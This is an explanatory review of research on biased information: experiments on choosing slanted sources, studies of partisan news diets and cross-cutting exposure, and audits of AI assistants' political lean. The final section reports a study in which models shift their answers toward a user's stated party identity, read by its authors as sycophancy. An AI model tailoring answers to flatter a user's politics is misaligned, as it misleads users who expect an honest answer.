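Paying for a mixture may not have been wise. These students also learned whether each unseen number was high or low, and with that information someone who calculated perfectly would do equally well with any three numbers. A mixture was worth paying for only if it made the arithmetic easier. Students who were worse at combining numbers did buy mixtures more often, which suggests that some of them knew they were bad at it. In a later set of rounds, the computer submitted the plain average of whichever three numbers the student had chosen, which made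 a mixture worth far more than its price to every student. Demand rose, but at the highest prices students still chose a mixture only about 35% of the time.

The task was also easier than choosing between biased advisers. The slant was visible in the numbers themselves, and the unseen numbers were unrelated to the ones on the screen. Students never had to work out what a source would have said if the truth had been different, or what its silence meant, which is the step that makes commission and omission hard to tell apart. The prior also favoured neither side, so no source was like-minded or opposed. The 63% therefore measures how well people interpret one-sided information, and people could still be poor at choosing where to get it.

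### Learning a slant from experience

Users have to work out the slant of a newspaper or an assistant for themselves. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, in *Biased Misinformation Distorts Beliefs*, gave 200 people online a simple version of this problem. Participants managed an imaginary art gallery and repeatedly chose which of two paintings to sell. Agencies then estimated the price. Some overstated it by $3 on average, some understated it by $3, and others were neutral. Participants first saw the true price next to each estimate, which let them learn how the agencies leaned. Later they saw only the estimate, although their bonus still depended on the true price.

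Participants learned the direction of the slant fairly well. When asked whether an agency's estimates were too high, too low or about right, they classified the biased agencies correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But they corrected for only part of the slant. In a model fitted to their choices, the correction relative to neutral agencies was $1.90 for agencies that overstated prices and $0.95 for those that understated them, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who were better at telling the agencies apart also corrected more.

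Biased agencies also made honest ones look biased. After a period without true prices, participants who had dealt with an overstating agency tended to think that its neutral partner understated prices, while those who had dealt with an understating agency tended to think that its partner overstated them. A later version of the paper, *Under-Correction of Biased Information Results in Distorted Beliefs*, explains both errors with one process. When an estimate differs from what a person expected, she adjusts her opinion of both the painting and the agency. An inflated estimate therefore makes her think the painting is worth a little more, so an honest estimate of the same painting looks too low.

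Participants chose the more valuable painting about 6.5 percentage points less often while they were learning the slant, when they could see the true prices, than they did afterwards. Vidal-Perez and colleagues conclude that working out the agencies' biases had taken attention away from the paintings. The slant was unusually simple, a fixed sum that anyone could add or subtract. Participants didn't choose their agencies, so the experiment can't show whether they would have avoided the biased ones.

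### When the answer affects other people

In all the tasks above, people had only their own winnings to consider. *Selective exposure reduces voluntary contributions* (Innocenti and Rohde, 2025) instead tested a group decision, with 4,187 members of the German Internet Panel, a long-running survey based on a random sample of the population. Participants were put in groups of four, and each had €10 to keep or contribute to a common project. Every euro in the project paid each member either 50 cents or 10 cents. At 50 cents the group doubled its money, and at 10 cents it lost more than half. At either rate, contributors lost money on each euro they put in, so a purely selfish player had no use for information about the project.

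Participants began with a probability of 25%, 50% or 75% that the return was high. Most could then consult one of two sources, one that leaned towards reporting a low return and one that leaned towards a high one. Both were biased by commission and had the answer half the time. Innocenti and Rohde told participants the correct probability after each message, so they didn't have to work it out themselves.

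Of those offered information, 87% took it, and 65% of those people chose the source that leaned low. The prior made no detectable difference to which source they chose. None of the four rules from Santa Barbara can explain this, because a person following any of them would switch sources as the prior moved from 25% to 75%. Average contributions were €6.13 among people offered information and €6.94 among people who weren't.

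Participants with selfish motives were about 5 percentage points more likely than generous ones to choose the source that leaned high. Innocenti and Rohde therefore doubt that many people chose a source because it was likely to give them an excuse to keep their money. They suggest that people look for proof that what they already want to do is right. People who want to contribute would then choose the low-leaning source, because only it can prove that the return is high, while people who don't would choose the high-leaning source, because only it can prove that contributing is a waste. Participants stated their motives after deciding, so some may have been rationalising. But those who had shown more willingness to pay for environmental protection in earlier surveys also favoured the low-leaning source. The instructions stressed which source could give certainty about which return, and this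 may have encouraged people to look for proof.

Generous people may have been looking for a reason to give, but most didn't get the proof they wanted, and contributions fell. People who consulted the low-leaning source and heard "low" contributed €5.82 on average, while those who got proof of a high return contributed €7.62. About three times as many people heard "low" as got proof. Innocenti and Rohde attribute part of the fall to lower average beliefs, but that can't be the main reason, because correct updating leaves the average belief unchanged. A better explanation is that people reacted to the direction of the news and took little notice of its size. Without information, they contributed about the same whether the chance of a high return was 25% or 75%.

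Contributing less was sometimes the better decision. Innocenti and Rohde scored each decision from 0 to 1, giving a full contribution a 1 when the return was high and a 0 when it was low. The average score rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.54, because decisions improved on projects that weren't worth supporting.

### From coloured balls to familiar names

Participants in the Santa Barbara experiment had no reason to hope for one ball colour over another, and the likelier colour kept changing, so their confirmation-seeking can't have come from loyalty or from enjoying agreement. Nor did they doubt the advisers' quality, because the probabilities were on the screen. A mistake in reasoning was enough to produce the behaviour, and the same mistake could affect how people choose a doctor or a financial adviser, where partisanship plays no part. Fact-checking a source won't help someone who misunderstands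 which of its messages are informative. Charness and colleagues suggest that it might work better to show people useful sources they wouldn't have chosen, since participants used good advisers well once they had them. They leave it to later experiments to test whether training can improve the choice itself.

That suggestion is the hardest part to apply to politics. A participant has no grudge against an adviser that leans towards green, but a Republican may distrust a newspaper she associates with Democrats and dismiss even its conclusive messages. She may also disagree with other readers about where it leans. Calford and Chakraborty point out that some people consider the Huffington Post or Fox News balanced, although the ratings site AllSides places the first on the left and the second on the right. They also cite a 2019 Gallup study in which 72% of Democrats but only 31% of Republicans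 thought there were enough sources to sort out the facts. These experiments don't reproduce the choice faced by someone who believes that every opposed source is dishonest, or by someone choosing between named AI assistants with no published error rates.

The experiments also can't show how much real-world partisan reading comes from faulty reasoning, because someone who follows the confirmation-seekers' mistaken rule may read the same outlets as someone who enjoys agreement or someone who has chosen well.

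## Partisan news: what people choose, and what happens when their sources change

People know news outlets by name and have opinions about them, unlike the advisers in the laboratory. The most useful studies of news choice record what people choose and also vary what they know about an outlet or change which outlets they see.

### The name on the story

Iyengar and Hahn (2009), in *Red Media, Blue Media*, offered people news headlines and varied whether each was labelled Fox News, CNN, NPR or the BBC. Republicans and conservatives preferred stories labelled Fox News and avoided those labelled CNN or NPR. Democrats and liberals avoided Fox News and split their attention about equally between CNN and NPR. The stories were the same under every label, so differences in topic or writing can't explain the result.

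Republicans preferred Fox News even for stories about crime and travel. A travel story gives a Republican little to agree or disagree with, so wanting her politics confirmed doesn't obviously explain why she would choose Fox News's version. She may trust the outlet more, or be used to it. Iyengar and Hahn showed that people choose stories by the outlet's name, but choices from a list of headlines are weak evidence of how one-sided people's everyday reading is.

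### How separate people's news diets are

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2011), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, measured everyday reading with an isolation index. The index is the average share of conservatives among visitors to the sites that conservatives use, minus the same average for the sites that liberals use. If those shares were 60% and 53%, for example, the index would be 0.07. It is zero if both groups use the same sites and one if they never share a site. Levy (2020), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, reports that Gentzkow and Shapiro's estimates for online news were between 0.07 and 0.08. People's contacts with neighbours, colleagues and relatives were more segregated than their online news.

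Peterson, Goel and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Selective Exposure in Online News Consumption*, tracked reading during the 2016 presidential campaign and found two to three times as much isolation in election news as earlier studies had. Levy found a similar level in 2018. Each team handled its data differently, so these results don't prove that Americans' reading had become three times as segregated. Levy also compared the same commercial browsing panel in 2007–2008 and 2017–2018 and found that segregation had hardly changed.

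People can also get similar news from different sites. Peterson and colleagues found that partisans strongly preferred like-minded outlets, even though the articles people read differed little in slant.

Social media is more divided than the rest of the web. Among Facebook users in Levy's study, the isolation index was 0.14 for news sites they reached without Facebook, 0.18 for sites they reached through links from friends, and 0.43 for sites they reached through the pages of outlets they had subscribed to. Subscriptions therefore seem to be a bigger concern than one-sided news from friends, which is the usual worry. But in the commercial panel, only 4% of an average American's visits to news sites came through Facebook, so even a very divided feed had little effect on how divided their news reading was overall.

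Television segregates far more Americans by partisan news source than web browsing does. In *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*, Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2022) tracked tens of thousands of Americans a month from 2016 to 2019. They counted people as segregated if they spent at least half of their news time in a month on outlets from one political side. By that measure, about 17% of Americans were segregated through television and about 4% through web browsing on a computer.

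The 17% figure depends on how segregation is defined, and it treats CNN as left-leaning. It falls to about 9% if only MSNBC counts as left-leaning television and a person has to spend three quarters of her news time on one side. Muise and colleagues also analysed television and the web separately, so someone who watches only Fox News but reads The New York Times online would still count as segregated. On the looser definition, 26% of people aged 55 or over were segregated through television, compared with 7% of those under 25.

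One-sided news diets also tend to be short-lived. Of the people who had a left-leaning online diet in one month, only 21% still had one the next month, and 2% kept it up for six months. For right-leaning online diets, the figures were 29% and 6%. One-sided television diets were between 4.5 and 10 times as likely to last six months, but they too ended sooner than a snapshot of the audience would suggest.

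Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, measured hours instead of shares and found that about 15% of Americans watch more than eight hours of partisan television a month, or roughly 16 minutes a day. Most of these viewers stick to one partisan channel. In an earlier draft, described by Lempinen (2023) in *Love Fox?*, only 13% of registered Republicans who watched more than eight hours of Fox News a month also watched an hour or more of national broadcast news. Among Democrats who watched that much MSNBC or CNN, 36% did. Fewer than one in ten in either party watched four hours of the other side's network.

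Most Americans don't live in partisan echo chambers, but tens of millions have something close to one on television. Many of those people are not committed partisans. Weak partisans, independents and supporters of the other party make up over half of the partisan channels' audience.

### Why people choose congenial news

A Fox News viewer who never watches CNN may be choosing sensibly. If she is confident in her views and thinks both channels are biased by commission, Fox News is the better choice for her under the theory. She may also be judging a channel's quality by how well its reports fit her beliefs. If nothing could change her vote, she may as well watch the channel she enjoys.

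People may choose a partisan channel for reasons that have little to do with politics. Broockman and Kalla argue that other features attract viewers, who then form a habit of watching a channel whose slant they don't fully share. That would explain why so much of the audience isn't strongly partisan.

She could also be mistaken about the alternative. In *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, Peterson and Kagalwala combined surveys with browsing records and found that people were hostile to the other party's news sources even though they rarely encountered them. They argue that people judge these outlets by negative and inaccurate stereotypes, which direct experience can correct. Someone who avoids CNN because she wrongly believes it invents its stories is reasoning correctly from a false premise.

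Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2019), in *Do People Value More Informative News?*, tested whether people want only information from an outlet by changing what they believed about it. Their main experiment, with 4,631 Americans, used an estimate by the Congressional Budget Office, the nonpartisan agency that assesses the cost of legislation. The office estimated that the Trump healthcare plan of 2017 would reduce the deficit by $119 billion and leave 23 million more people uninsured. Republicans could cite the first number and Democrats the second.

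Participants estimated how likely it was that The New York Times had reported only the first number, only the second, or both. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the Times had reported both. They then offered everyone free access to a Times article about the office's estimates for Trump's tax plan.

An article that gives both numbers is at least as useful as one that gives either number alone, whatever the reader already believes and whatever she has to decide. People who wanted only information should therefore have become more interested in the Times when they learned that it had left nothing out. Learning this raised people's estimate of the chance that the paper withheld nothing by 6.9 percentage points, but the share who wanted the article fell by 3.5 percentage points, or 12%.

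The sensible reasons for preferring a like-minded source can't explain this, because they all concern a choice between sources that are incomplete or unreliable in different ways. The result also held in a version of the experiment that Chopra and colleagues designed to rule out differences in curiosity between the groups. In another version, they changed how many statistics people thought the article contained, without changing beliefs about suppression, and found no sign that people were avoiding the effort of reading more numbers.

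Accuracy mattered little too. When Chopra and colleagues told people, truthfully, that CNN had made a false claim about Trump, those people thought less of CNN's reporting but were just as likely to want its article on his impeachment. Democrats who learned that the Times had slanted a headline to the left in a potentially misleading way also rated the newspaper's quality lower but wanted its news as much as before.

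These experiments are good evidence that people want something from news besides information, and the pattern across readers broadly fits a wish to have their views confirmed. They don't show that this wish accounts for most news choices. Most of the people who would otherwise have wanted the Times article still wanted it, and nobody had anything at stake in choosing well. A voter undecided on a housing bond might care more about completeness than someone reading about a tax plan she already has a view on.

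### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

If partisan viewers already got the information they needed from their own side, a month of watching the other side should teach them little. Broockman and Kalla tested this in 2020. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and very little CNN or MSNBC, and invited them by letter to take paid surveys. The experiment included 763 people who said they would watch CNN for money. Of these, 92% called themselves Republicans, and the group reported watching 14 hours of Fox News a week (CJR, *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable*, 2022). Their average age was 54, and nearly all were white (Lempinen, *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, 2022).

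The researchers chose 304 of the 763 participants at random and paid them $15 an hour to watch CNN in the evenings from 31 August to 25 September. The other 459 carried on as usual, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*. Broockman and Kalla told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that they sent the viewers surveys about the programmes at unpredictable times and paid them only if they answered correctly. The viewers got 12.4 of 15 questions right on average. They watched 5.8 hours of CNN a week, and less Fox News than before.

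The two channels covered different events that month. CNN concentrated on Covid and election security, while Fox News concentrated on race and protests. Fox News gave its viewers almost no information about how much higher infection rates were in the United States than in other countries. But it covered the Abraham Accords, the agreements that normalised relations between Israel and some Arab states, about 15 times as much as CNN did. Broockman and Kalla call this "partisan coverage filtering", which is bias by omission in the terms used here.

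Three days after the payments ended, people in the CNN group were 13 percentage points less likely than the others to agree that Black Lives Matter activists would shoot many more police officers if Joe Biden won. They were 10 points less likely to believe that Biden's supporters were happy when police officers got shot, and 11 points less likely to think that containing violent protesters was more important for the president than dealing with the coronavirus. They were also less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes, and more supportive of voting by mail.

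Deeper attitudes barely changed. The researchers found no change in party loyalty or in views on race, climate change and policing, and no effect on how people voted. Viewers did become slightly cooler towards their own side, rating Trump 3 points lower on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), but their trust in Biden did not rise.

These viewers were also less inclined than the comparison group to agree that Fox News, their usual source, would discuss it if Trump did something bad. The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. They also thought worse of Fox News than the comparison group did, but no better of CNN.

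The theory predicts this for a confident person whose usual source slants by omission, since only the opposed source can show her something new. The result also suggests that Fox News viewers hadn't properly allowed for what Fox leaves out, or CNN's reports of Trump's mistakes would have surprised them less.

The experiment is weaker evidence that people ended up better informed overall. Participants swapped one slanted channel for another, and they learned more facts that favoured Democrats but fewer that favoured Republicans. Some of their new beliefs, such as those about stolen votes, were clearly more accurate, but they may have known less about subjects CNN neglected than if they had stayed with Fox News. Because they watched more CNN and less Fox News at the same time, the experiment can't show which change mattered more.

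According to Lempinen, two months later most of them had given up CNN and their opinions had returned to where they started. But Yale Alumni Magazine reports that Kalla described the later data as inconclusive. The viewers' return to Fox News, even after they had seen evidence that it left things out, fits what Chopra and colleagues found.

### Changing a feed or a homepage

Levy tested something closer to ordinary life than paying people $15 an hour to watch the other side's news. In February and March 2018, 37,494 American Facebook users took a survey they had reached through advertisements. Near the end, a random third saw an offer to subscribe to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC and The New York Times. Another third saw an offer of four conservative ones, such as Fox News and The Wall Street Journal, and the rest saw no offer. Participants could subscribe with one click and were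 not paid for it. Facebook then chose which posts to show subscribers, who could read or ignore them.

Of the participants offered outlets opposed to their views, 48% subscribed to at least one, compared with 59% of those offered like-minded outlets. The difference would probably be much larger if people were determined to avoid the other side. Participants also read the opposed outlets. Among those whose browsing Levy could track, the offer raised visits to these outlets' websites by 79% over two weeks, though only from 1.7 visits to about 3.

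About 17,600 people took a second survey two months later. Their political opinions had not changed. The estimated effect was 0.005 standard deviations, and the largest effect consistent with the data was less than 1% of the gap between liberals and conservatives. There was no strong effect on factual knowledge either.

Feelings did change slightly. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party was 0.58 points smaller among those offered opposing outlets than among those offered like-minded ones. For people who subscribed, Levy estimates the difference at 0.96 points. The same gap had grown by 3.8 to 10.5 points over the 20 years to 2016, depending on the measure. Most of the change came from warmer feelings towards the other party. The effect was largest on a question about how hard people found it to see things from the other party's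 point of view, and Levy suggests that they had come to understand its arguments without being persuaded by them.

Facebook's algorithm weakened the treatment. Over two weeks, offering people opposed outlets added 31 posts from those outlets to their feeds, while offering like-minded outlets added 64. Some of the difference arose because fewer people subscribed to opposed outlets, but the largest part arose because the algorithm showed people fewer posts from the opposed outlets they had subscribed to. Levy notes that this need not reflect a policy of hiding opposing views. The algorithm ranks posts by signs of a user's interest, which depend partly on past behaviour.

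Guess, Barberá and colleagues (2021), in *The consequences of online partisan media*, changed a different default, the browser homepage. During the 2018 midterm campaign, they recruited 1,037 people from a nationally representative online panel. They paid some to make Fox News their homepage and follow it on social media, and others to do the same with HuffPost, a left-leaning site. Participants had to keep the new homepage for a month, but they didn't have to read anything on it. The researchers assigned outlets without regard to people's politics, so the new source matched some participants' views and opposed others'.

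Records of about 19 million web visits showed that people's news reading changed for at least eight weeks. Participants briefly knew more about recent events, but there was little sign that their opinions or their feelings about the parties changed. Exposure to either site did reduce their trust in the mainstream press, as *Partisan media sites may not sway opinions* (University of Illinois, 2021) also reports, and Guess and colleagues could still detect this up to a year later. That may matter more than a small change of opinion would have, because a reader who distrusts mainstream outlets will learn less from them whatever they publish.

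A much larger experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced like-minded material instead of adding new sources. From late September to late December 2020, Facebook showed some of the 23,377 American users in the study about a third less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. After the election, the researchers found no measurable effect on polarization. This can be reconciled with Levy's result, because most of the effect there seemed to come from adding opposed outlets, and the extra like-minded ones did little.

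### When opposing views push people away

One well-known experiment found that exposure to opposing views increased polarization instead of moderating people's views. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail and colleagues (2018) recruited Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They paid a random group to spend a month following an automated account that retweeted messages from the other side's politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups. Participants also had to turn off Twitter's ranking of posts, so that they would see the messages, and answer weekly surveys to show they had read them.

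Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but that shift could have been due to chance. The researchers measured opinions at the end of the month, so the experiment can't show whether the backlash lasted.

People who knew a source's slant and updated correctly would not shift this way on average, so something else must explain the backlash. People may argue back in their heads and find their own arguments convincing, or treat hostile messages as a sign of what the other side is like.

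Backlash also seems to be uncommon. Levy looked for it among people offered opposing outlets and found no evidence of it. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* reports an experiment with 958 Americans that used more extreme material than CNN or The Wall Street Journal. We might expect such material to provoke people more, but the experiment found few "boomerang" effects.

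### Why the results differ

The four main experiments differ in what people saw and in how free they were to ignore it.

| Experiment | New material | Cost of ignoring it | Movement in opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* | About 6 hours of CNN a week | Lost pay | Towards the other side, on subjects CNN covered |
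| Levy | About 2 posts a day from opposed outlets | None | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues | A partisan homepage and social media posts | None | Little or none |
| Bail and colleagues | Retweets from the other side's public figures and groups | Lost pay | Away from the other side, among Republicans |

Levy suggests that choice explains the contrast with the Twitter experiment. A conservative who gets angry at MSNBC will not subscribe to it on Facebook, or will scroll past its posts, but she may read them if someone pays her to. Anger among people like her could then produce the backlash. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Fox News viewers were also paid to watch and had to prove that they did, yet they moved towards the other side.

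The Fox News viewers had agreed in advance to watch CNN if paid, which would have kept out anyone who couldn't bear it. But the Twitter users had also agreed to take part in a paid study, and Republicans who watched 14 hours of Fox News a week were probably not unusually open-minded. Most of them had a negative view of CNN before the experiment.

The material itself is a more promising explanation. An evening of CNN contains reports of events that Fox News left out. A politician's tweet mostly reminds an opponent that the other side disagrees with her, so a feed of opposing opinions may contain very little of the evidence that a like-minded source withholds. However, no experiment has compared the two kinds of material on the same people. Extreme partisan sites also provoke little backlash, which suggests that unwelcome opinions don't usually drive people away either.

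Low exposure probably explains why the Facebook experiment changed no opinions. CNN viewers watched more than 20 hours in under a month, while Levy's participants got about 30 extra posts in two weeks, among the more than 2,000 that a typical user saw. The questions also differed. Broockman and Kalla asked about particular claims that the channels had just covered, so viewers could easily have learned something about them. On broader matters such as climate change or whom to vote for, their participants changed their views no more than Levy's did.

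The CNN viewers ended up feeling less warmly towards their own side's politicians, while the Facebook users felt more warmly towards the other party. This may be because the CNN viewers heard about failures that Fox News hadn't reported, while the Facebook users mostly came across the other side's reasoning. Both changes were so small that a person would hardly notice them in herself.

How long people kept following a new source depended on whether it took effort. A Facebook subscription keeps delivering posts until someone cancels it, and 12 weeks later Levy could still detect a shift in the news sites people visited. Watching CNN meant choosing it again every evening, and most people stopped when the payments ended. A month is also short compared with the years that many viewers spend with one channel. Lempinen cites research by DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) which found that Fox News significantly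 increased the Republican vote. A one-month experiment could not be expected to reproduce or undo that effect.

None of these experiments measured whether people made better decisions by their own standards. The closest evidence comes from the CNN experiment, which found that the new information didn't change participants' presidential vote. That isn't surprising for strong partisans, since a month of unwelcome facts may correct many of their beliefs without bringing them close to switching sides. A ballot measure on which the parties don't take clear positions would be a better test.

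Broockman and Kalla's participants could have learned what each channel left out by watching both. In a CNN interview quoted by CJR, Kalla said that the researchers had tried to encourage this, but that viewers "don't want to engage in that hard work".

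## How far today's assistants differ, and how they adapt to the user

Republicans who switched from Fox News to CNN knew which way each channel leaned. A user who wants an AI assistant with opposing values likewise needs to know which way each assistant leans. The available assistants must also lean in different directions, and the lean must still be there when she asks her question. Researchers check these conditions with audits, in which they put the same questions to several assistants and score the answers.

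### Answers about political issues

In 2025 Americans saw nearly every assistant as left-leaning. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then collected 180,126 assessments of the answers from 10,007 Americans. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a leftward slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times as strong as Google's. Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased output, came second.

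The researchers also told some models to be neutral. People rated the resulting answers less slanted and better, and were more willing to use those models. These answers contained more words such as "complex" and "balance". Such cautious wording suits a question like the death penalty, where people often agree on the facts and disagree about values. But it could hide that the evidence favours one side on a question like whether a housing bond lowers rents. Hall accepts that a correct answer may not look neutral, so these ratings are a better guide to which assistants people will trust than to which are accurate.

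Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, used the same questions for a Washington Post test of newer models in June 2026. He limited answers to 30 words and noted whether each contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The percentages below come from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, and the model versions from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

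| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Only right-leaning arguments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Google's model was again the least slanted, but the ranking of other companies had changed. In 2025, readers saw DeepSeek's models as close to neutral. A year later, DeepSeek's answers were the most one-sided after OpenAI's. Some of the difference may come from the method, since the earlier result relied on the judgement of 10,000 readers and the later one on a single reporter's coding of the answers.

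The models now differ a good deal in how one-sided they are, but much less in which way they lean. A conservative who wants to hear the other side has several assistants to choose from, but a progressive has only Grok, the one model that gave more than an occasional right-leaning answer. Even Grok was more likely to give her a purely left-leaning one. Grok is one of the two most balanced models, as Mediaite calls it, only when its answers are totaled across topics. It presented both sides less often than Claude or Arya did, and its one-sided answers leaned left on some topics and right on others. On trans rights, for example, it gave only right-leaning arguments, which The Decoder notes is Musk's own position. A user who chooses Grok for its average lean could therefore get the opposite of what she wanted on the question she cares about.

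Google and OpenAI said they couldn't reproduce the test's findings, but Schaul asked each question five times and found the results fairly stable, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Anthropic said that Claude normally has more room to add context. This objection is stronger, because the test shows what each model leaves out of a 30-word answer, and a model that omits the other side at that length may include it in a longer one.

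An assistant's answers to opinion questions may also be a poor guide to its advice on a ballot measure. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* cites work by Barmettler in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. A referendum resembles the voter's housing bond more than a question about abolishing the electoral college does.

### Picking candidates

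Two assistants can disagree almost completely about which candidate to vote for. On 21 October 2026, a research team called Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 for a recommendation in 479 races for Congress and state governor. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the method and the published data. The prompt told the models to name one candidate and not to hedge. Both could search the web, and Convovo asked each model each question three times.

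GPT recommended a Democrat in 1,082 of the 1,111 answers in which it chose a major-party candidate (97%), and Grok recommended a Republican in 952 of 1,038 (92%). These percentages exclude 313 refusals by GPT and 375 by Grok, as well as a few recommendations of other candidates. Across each model's 1,437 answers, including refusals, GPT recommended a Democrat in 75% and Grok a Republican in 66%.

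The figures show that assistants with opposing political leanings exist, but not that either model leans heavily. A model that scored every Democrat at 51 and every Republican at 49 would recommend the Democrat every time. This may partly explain why Grok looks so much more conservative here than in the Washington Post's test, although Convovo also used a later version.

Nearly uniform advice is also nearly useless to a voter choosing between two candidates, because an assistant that recommends the Democrat whoever is running gives her no information about this race. Its rare exceptions could be valuable, as when a hawk opposes a war. A Democrat should take notice if GPT recommends a Republican, but only if the reason is that the Democratic candidate is unusually weak. GPT recommended a Republican in 29 of 1,111 answers, and some of those could be random variation.

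Ordinary users would probably not have seen these recommendations. Convovo used the API, the interface developers use to build products on a model. It found that the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. OpenAI told the news site TechCrunch that an API test does not represent the experience of using ChatGPT. That is a fair objection to treating the 97% as a measure of ChatGPT, but it doesn't apply to products that other firms build on the API.

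Convovo couldn't fully control what it was testing either. Each request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) that the researchers could neither read nor remove. In a follow-up with web search switched off, one version kept the original question and another listed the candidates with their parties. With the list, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. That version changed both the search setting and the question, so its result alone can't show which change made Grok refuse.

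Real voters usually tell an assistant something about what they want, and this can affect its advice more than the choice of assistant does. Miyazaki and Hall tested five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on Japan's February 2026 election, using invented voters and a ballot with eleven parties. According to Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, changing a voter's stance on one policy moved the models' party recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing characteristics such as gender or region moved them by 0.5 to 7 points. An adviser who serves the user's own values should respond this way, giving policy views much more weight than demographics.

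But all five models recommended the Japanese Communist Party, at the far left of the parties on the ballot, to voters with left-leaning views. APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, attributes the results to the sources the models could access. A left-leaning voter who asked a second company's assistant would have received the same recommendation and might have taken it as independent confirmation, though it told her little more than the first.

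### Assistants built for conservatives

A user could try to avoid this uncertainty by choosing an assistant that advertises its politics. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested two of these, Arya from the social network Gab and Truth Search from Donald Trump's Truth Social, alongside five mainstream chatbots. The researchers gave each one two political quizzes and asked every question three times.

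Pew's quiz placed Arya in its furthest-right category, "faith and flag conservative". When asked to rate the parties out of 100, Arya gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70, while nearly every other chatbot rated them equally or declined. But its answers to 42.5% of the questions varied when the questions were repeated. In the Washington Post's test, it gave only left-leaning arguments half the time and only right-leaning ones 3% of the time. Gab may have changed the model between the two tests, or Arya may pick conservative options from a list but use mainstream arguments when it writes its own answer. Either way, someone who chose Arya to hear conservative arguments would often not have heard them.

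Truth Search cited only a handful of conservative outlets, yet its answers placed it on the left in both quizzes. Many of the articles it cited had little to do with the question. Truth Search is built on Perplexity, an AI search engine, and Brookings suggests that Truth Social adjusted Perplexity's sources but did little to change its answers. A user who judged Truth Search's lean by its citations would have wrongly concluded that it leaned right.

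### Changes between versions

A user's knowledge of an assistant can also go out of date quickly. In July 2025, Grok received new instructions to assume that some media information is biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Users complained of a shift to the right after Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental". The same month, Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised a fix by morning, and the next day's version named low birth rates instead.

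Brookings cites a New York Times comparison in which Grok's answers moved to the right on more than half of a set of political questions between May and July. Brookings' own tests found a rightward shift on one of two quizzes, but the other still classed Grok as an "establishment liberal". Ordinary readers may not have noticed any change. In his Free Systems essay *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that Americans rated Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer.

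Versions also differ in whether they answer. Brookings found that Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered the quiz questions, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, repeatedly refused. A user who relied on the older model's lean would have lost it with the update. Researchers have to test models repeatedly to catch such changes. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) did this from July to November 2024 with questions designed to track models across updates, but most audits cover only a single point in time.

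### The same assistant with different users

Even a single version of an assistant can lean differently depending on who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and changed only a short opening sentence. The asker wrote either "as a conservative Republican" or "as a progressive Democrat", or gave no identity. The researchers compared each answer with those of real Democrats and Republicans on the 500 questions that divided the parties most.

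When the user stated no identity, the models were closer to Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. That share rose to between 85% and 93% when the user identified as a progressive Democrat. It fell to between 14% and 43% when the user identified as a conservative Republican, so every model was then closer to Republicans on most questions.

Törnberg and Schimmel calculate that the models' answers moved eight times as far for the conservative as for the progressive, measured by their distance from each party's answers. The ratio is smaller when measured by the share of questions that changed sides, which moved by 28 to 62 points for the conservative and 10 to 17 for the progressive. Models whose answers initially match Democrats' on three quarters of questions also have less room to move left.

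Törnberg and Schimmel interpret the shift as sycophancy, but the models may instead have taken the opening sentence as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that merely following instructions would produce the opposite of the pattern they found, in which the models that started furthest left moved furthest right. This argument isn't convincing, because models that obeyed such an instruction would end up in roughly the same place wherever they began, so those that started furthest left would move the most.

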